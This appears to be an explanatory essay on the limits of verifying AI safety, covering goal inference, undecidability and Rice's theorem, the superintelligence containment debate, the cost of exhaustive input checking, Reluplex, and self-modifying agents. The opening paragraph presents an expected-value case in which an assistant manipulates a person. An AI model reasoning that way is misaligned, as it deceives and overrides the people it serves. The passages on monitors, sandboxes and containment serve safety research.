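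An assistant may have a reason to manipulate a person if it is unsure whether the goals they would pursue afterwards would be what they truly want. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the person has a certain goal, and gives 1 percent to the possibility that they would truly want whatever they pursued after being manipulated. Leaving the person alone has a value of 10 either way. Manipulating them into pursuing something very easy has a value of 9 by the original goal and 200 by the new one. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates the person.

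*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for information about goals in the model's internal activity, without assuming any particular form of reward. This lets the researchers judge an agent's actions by what it appears to believe instead of by the facts. An agent that walks into a wall may have the wrong goal or a mistaken belief about where the walls are, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

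### Whether there is a true goal to find

The impossibility argument works only if two systems that behave identically can really have different goals. If a goal is only a way of describing behaviour, the chess player who wants to win but plays badly and the one who wants to lose and is good at losing are the same player described in two ways, and the verifier hasn't missed anything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of whether a system has goals.

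*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and that this process produces their preferences instead of being caused by them. It appeals to Occam's razor, since one mechanism replaces both a maximiser and a separate reward function for each context. This account resembles the first degenerate pair, in which a planner produces the behaviour without any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann count that pair as a failure of Occam's razor, but if the theory is right, the pair may be close to the truth.

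This reply works less well for the two versions of Alice, because they contain different code and would act differently if someone changed the part that estimates her chances. A difference revealed by such a change is a fact about the system, whether or not anyone calls it a difference in goals.

A verifier that can predict what a system will do may not need to know its goal. With the complete policy, it could look up what the system would do in any situation, but a real verifier sees only some situations and has to extrapolate to others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent can behave in a new environment, given its behaviour in a known one. The paper assumes that an internal model of the world guides the agent, so its predictions also depend on an assumption about how the agent plans.

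## Undecidability of safety questions about programs

A verifier that has a system's program and input has all the information it needs to predict what the system will do. Yet for many simple safety questions, no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, even with unlimited time. Computer scientists call these questions *undecidable*.

Undecidability is a third kind of limit, besides too little information and too little computing power. A safe program and an unsafe one have different texts, so the total variation distance between the verifier's views of them is 1. A verifier can quickly distinguish any given pair by comparing the text it receives with a stored copy of the unsafe program. But there are infinitely many programs, and no procedure correctly classifies all of them as safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls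 this obstacle "computational, not informational". But unlike the computational limits in earlier sections, it needs no hardness assumption, and unlimited computing power does not remove it.

### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable. Suppose a procedure D always answered correctly. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. G runs forever if D answers "yes" and stops if D answers "no". D's answer is therefore wrong when G is given its own text, so D cannot exist.

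Now suppose a verifier V could always decide whether a program ever performs some forbidden action. We could use V to find out whether any program a halts on any input i:

1. Write a program t that first runs a on i in a simulation, where nothing a does has an outside effect, and then performs the forbidden action.
2. Give the text of t to V, without running t.

Since t performs the forbidden action exactly when a halts on i, V would solve the halting problem, so V can't exist.

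Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. We can assume that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property in question, since otherwise we could use the opposite property. If b is a program that has the property, then for any program a and input i, the program "run a on i, then behave like b" has the property exactly when a halts on i. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. The theorem applies only to what programs do, so properties of their text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, can still be easy to decide.

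### What a verifier can still confirm

A verifier can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation happens, but it can't confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Running it for a trillion steps would reveal no violation, but wouldn't prove that it is safe.

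For some other rules, a verifier can't even confirm every violation. One rule in the same paper requires that every customer eventually get an answer. An answer to one customer is no evidence about the next, and a customer who has waited a long time may still get an answer.

A verifier can avoid wrong answers by clearing a program only when it finds a proof of safety, but every such verifier V misses some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a proof by which V would clear the program itself, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If V cleared this program, V would be wrong. So if V is never wrong, it never clears the program, and the program is safe. With a program of this kind, Pérez-Acle shows that any error-free set of rules n bits long omits a safe program only slightly longer than n bits. Anyone who knows that V is never wrong also knows that this program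 is safe and can add it to the list of cleared programs, but the extended verifier will still miss another safe program.

Letting the verifier answer "inconclusive" can help a great deal with undecidability, because the verifier may then be able to clear most programs that developers want to use without ever clearing an unsafe one. It didn't help in the indistinguishability argument, where the verifier could clear safe systems hardly more often than unsafe ones. Simulations by Pérez-Acle on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are deliberately designed rather than typical, although random programs may not resemble the ones developers write.

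### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Their argument has two main premises.

Premise 1: The system can run any program on any input, and at least one of its possible operations harms people.

Premise 2: Containing the system requires a procedure that correctly decides, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people.

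The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. Deciding whether the program is harmful would mean deciding whether the computation halts, which no algorithm can do for every computation, so no containment procedure exists. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan adds that an observer couldn't tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which he says would make the algorithm unusable.

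The second premise requires more than a regulator needs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that developers want to know about particular programs. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system is correctly implemented. A verifier can also set a deadline and reject any program it hasn't cleared by then, which answers Rahwan's objection but means rejecting some safe programs.

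Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that a verifier can at best achieve a small but positive error rate, but this is true only if the verifier must always answer "harmful" or "harmless". They also mention about 40 Turing machines (idealised computers), each with only five internal states, that researchers believed would never halt but couldn't prove would not. In 2024, an online collaboration settled whether each five-state machine halts. No single method works for every number of states, but researchers can find new methods for particular cases.

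The first premise is meant to answer the objection about particular programs. If a fixed system can run any code it receives, including code that harms people, then which inputs lead to harm is undecidable even for that one system. CSER replies that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

They may not have to go that far. A web browser runs code from strangers in a *sandbox*, an environment without access to the user's files. If the sandbox is correctly built, the code can carry out any computation but can't delete those files, and proving this doesn't require knowing whether the code halts.

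A program can also be contained without predicting, before it starts, whether it will cause harm. A monitor could run it one step at a time and stop it just before a forbidden action, without solving the halting problem. The monitor would still have to recognise the harmful action in time, a difficulty that doesn't come from undecidability. Recognising it may be very hard if the harm appears only years later or results from many harmless-looking steps.

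Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of these replies. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. These requirements may well make verification impractical, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

A yes-or-no question about one program with one input is never undecidable in the mathematical sense, because one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", is correct, even if we don't know which. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* nevertheless claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably.

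### Machines that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems that can be checked. Developers would start with components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that need no further check.

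They also call for every system to be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input. If a separate program can correctly judge the outputs, it can replace every unacceptable one with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces an unacceptable output.

A language model in a loop may never stop, because each output can lead to another call. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps or a reward that falls over time, so that the system eventually loses more by continuing than it can gain. The counter gives the stronger guarantee because it works whatever the system's goals are, while the falling reward works only if the system pursues it.

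Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable, however. Consider a program that takes a number k, simulates another program for k steps, and performs the forbidden action if the simulated program has halted by then. It halts on every input, but is safe on every input if and only if the simulated program never halts. Safety becomes decidable if there is also a fixed limit on input length or on the number of steps, since a program can read only a limited part of its input in a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues assume fixed-length inputs in their neural-network example. They also stress that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned.

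### The cost of checking every input

Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits and always gives the same answer to the same input. A verifier that can recognise a bad answer can settle any question about the network's input–output behaviour by running it on all 2^n inputs. This would also find any input that triggers a backdoor.

For n = 80, a machine that checked a billion billion inputs per second would finish in about two weeks. For n = 300, there are about 2 × 10^90 inputs, and the same machine would need about 6 × 10^64 years. Yet 300 bits hold only about 38 characters of ordinary text.

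A similar method works for any program with limited memory. If the program has s bits of memory, including those that record its position in the code, and receives no further input, it can be in at most 2^s states. After 2^s steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such programs, but running one for 2^s steps may be impossible in practice.

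Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule applies only to a program's first T steps, any verifier that is always right must take nearly T steps on some program. Otherwise, a program could run the verifier on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. This result needs no hardness assumption, but it matters only when T is more steps than the verifier can run.

### Finding a violating input is NP-complete

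A verifier that has a network's weights might find a faster method than trying every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers networks whose hidden neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values with 0. It shows that determining whether some input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range is NP-complete when linear inequalities define both ranges.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For example, the condition "x or y or not z" becomes

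1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z))).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, this expression is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The network adds such expressions for m conditions, so its output reaches m exactly when all of them hold. A verifier that could always decide whether the output can reach m could therefore decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

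The inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, so the proof must also exclude values strictly between 0 and 1. The extra requirement printed in the paper doesn't exclude 0.5, and all the conditions would appear to hold if every input were 0.5. The proof is easy to repair by requiring that x − max(0, 2x − 1) be 0 for every input x, because this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

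A violating input is easy to check once someone has found it, but unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. Violations were also easier to confirm than compliance in the undecidable case. An efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems would remove the limit for networks, whereas no algorithm can solve the halting problem. NP-completeness also describes only the hardest networks, so it leaves open how hard it is to verify the ones in use.

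Katz and colleagues tested their verification method, Reluplex, on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Verification would be easy if it were known which ReLUs were active, because the network would then be linear, but there are 2^300 possible combinations. Reluplex considers the active and inactive cases of a ReLU separately only when it can't make the ReLU's input and output consistent by adjusting their values.

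One property set an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (lower scores are better). Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, after roughly 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In a different test of one of these 42 networks, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table it was supposed to replace.

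These proofs cover infinitely many inputs, while earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. But Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its results aren't fully guaranteed. *Conv-Reluplex (2026)* extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Language models are much larger than these networks, and nobody can express "harmful answer" as a set of linear inequalities.

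### Open-ended use

Some safety guarantees about a model still hold when it runs in a loop. If a verifier has shown that the model never outputs a certain command on any input it can receive, an agent that gets all its commands from the model will never issue that command, however long it runs. But the same check doesn't show what a series of permitted commands will lead to. If the agent can run code and store notes without limit, it can carry out any computation, and whether it will ever assemble a forbidden file from permitted pieces may again be undecidable.

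Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, against Melo and colleagues, that checking one finite system isn't enough if the system can change itself. The paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. A verifier can therefore check a machine of known size but has no general method that covers all sizes. Another theorem in the paper shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a system will remain safe after its next modification.

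Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. The theorems do not support so strong a conclusion. If a system's program and data must fit in a fixed amount of memory, rewriting the program only moves the system between finitely many states, and an exhaustive check covers them all. A developer could also require a proof that the new version is safe before accepting a modification. Some safe modifications would be rejected because they have no proof, but the system could keep changing.

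The paper also argues that any supervisor able to check a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, and so would need its own supervisor. But a program that checks proofs can be short and need not be able to find them. Similarly, a weak verifier can check some claims with help from a stronger party.

What a system does depends on both its program and its inputs. For an agent in open-ended use, the inputs include replies from people and other systems, which the verifier doesn't have in advance. Requiring safety on every possible input may be too strict, since an agent that orders medicines for a hospital could harm patients if it received false records. If safety is required only for the records the agent will actually receive, the verifier has to know what those are, and it can't learn that by analyzing the program.
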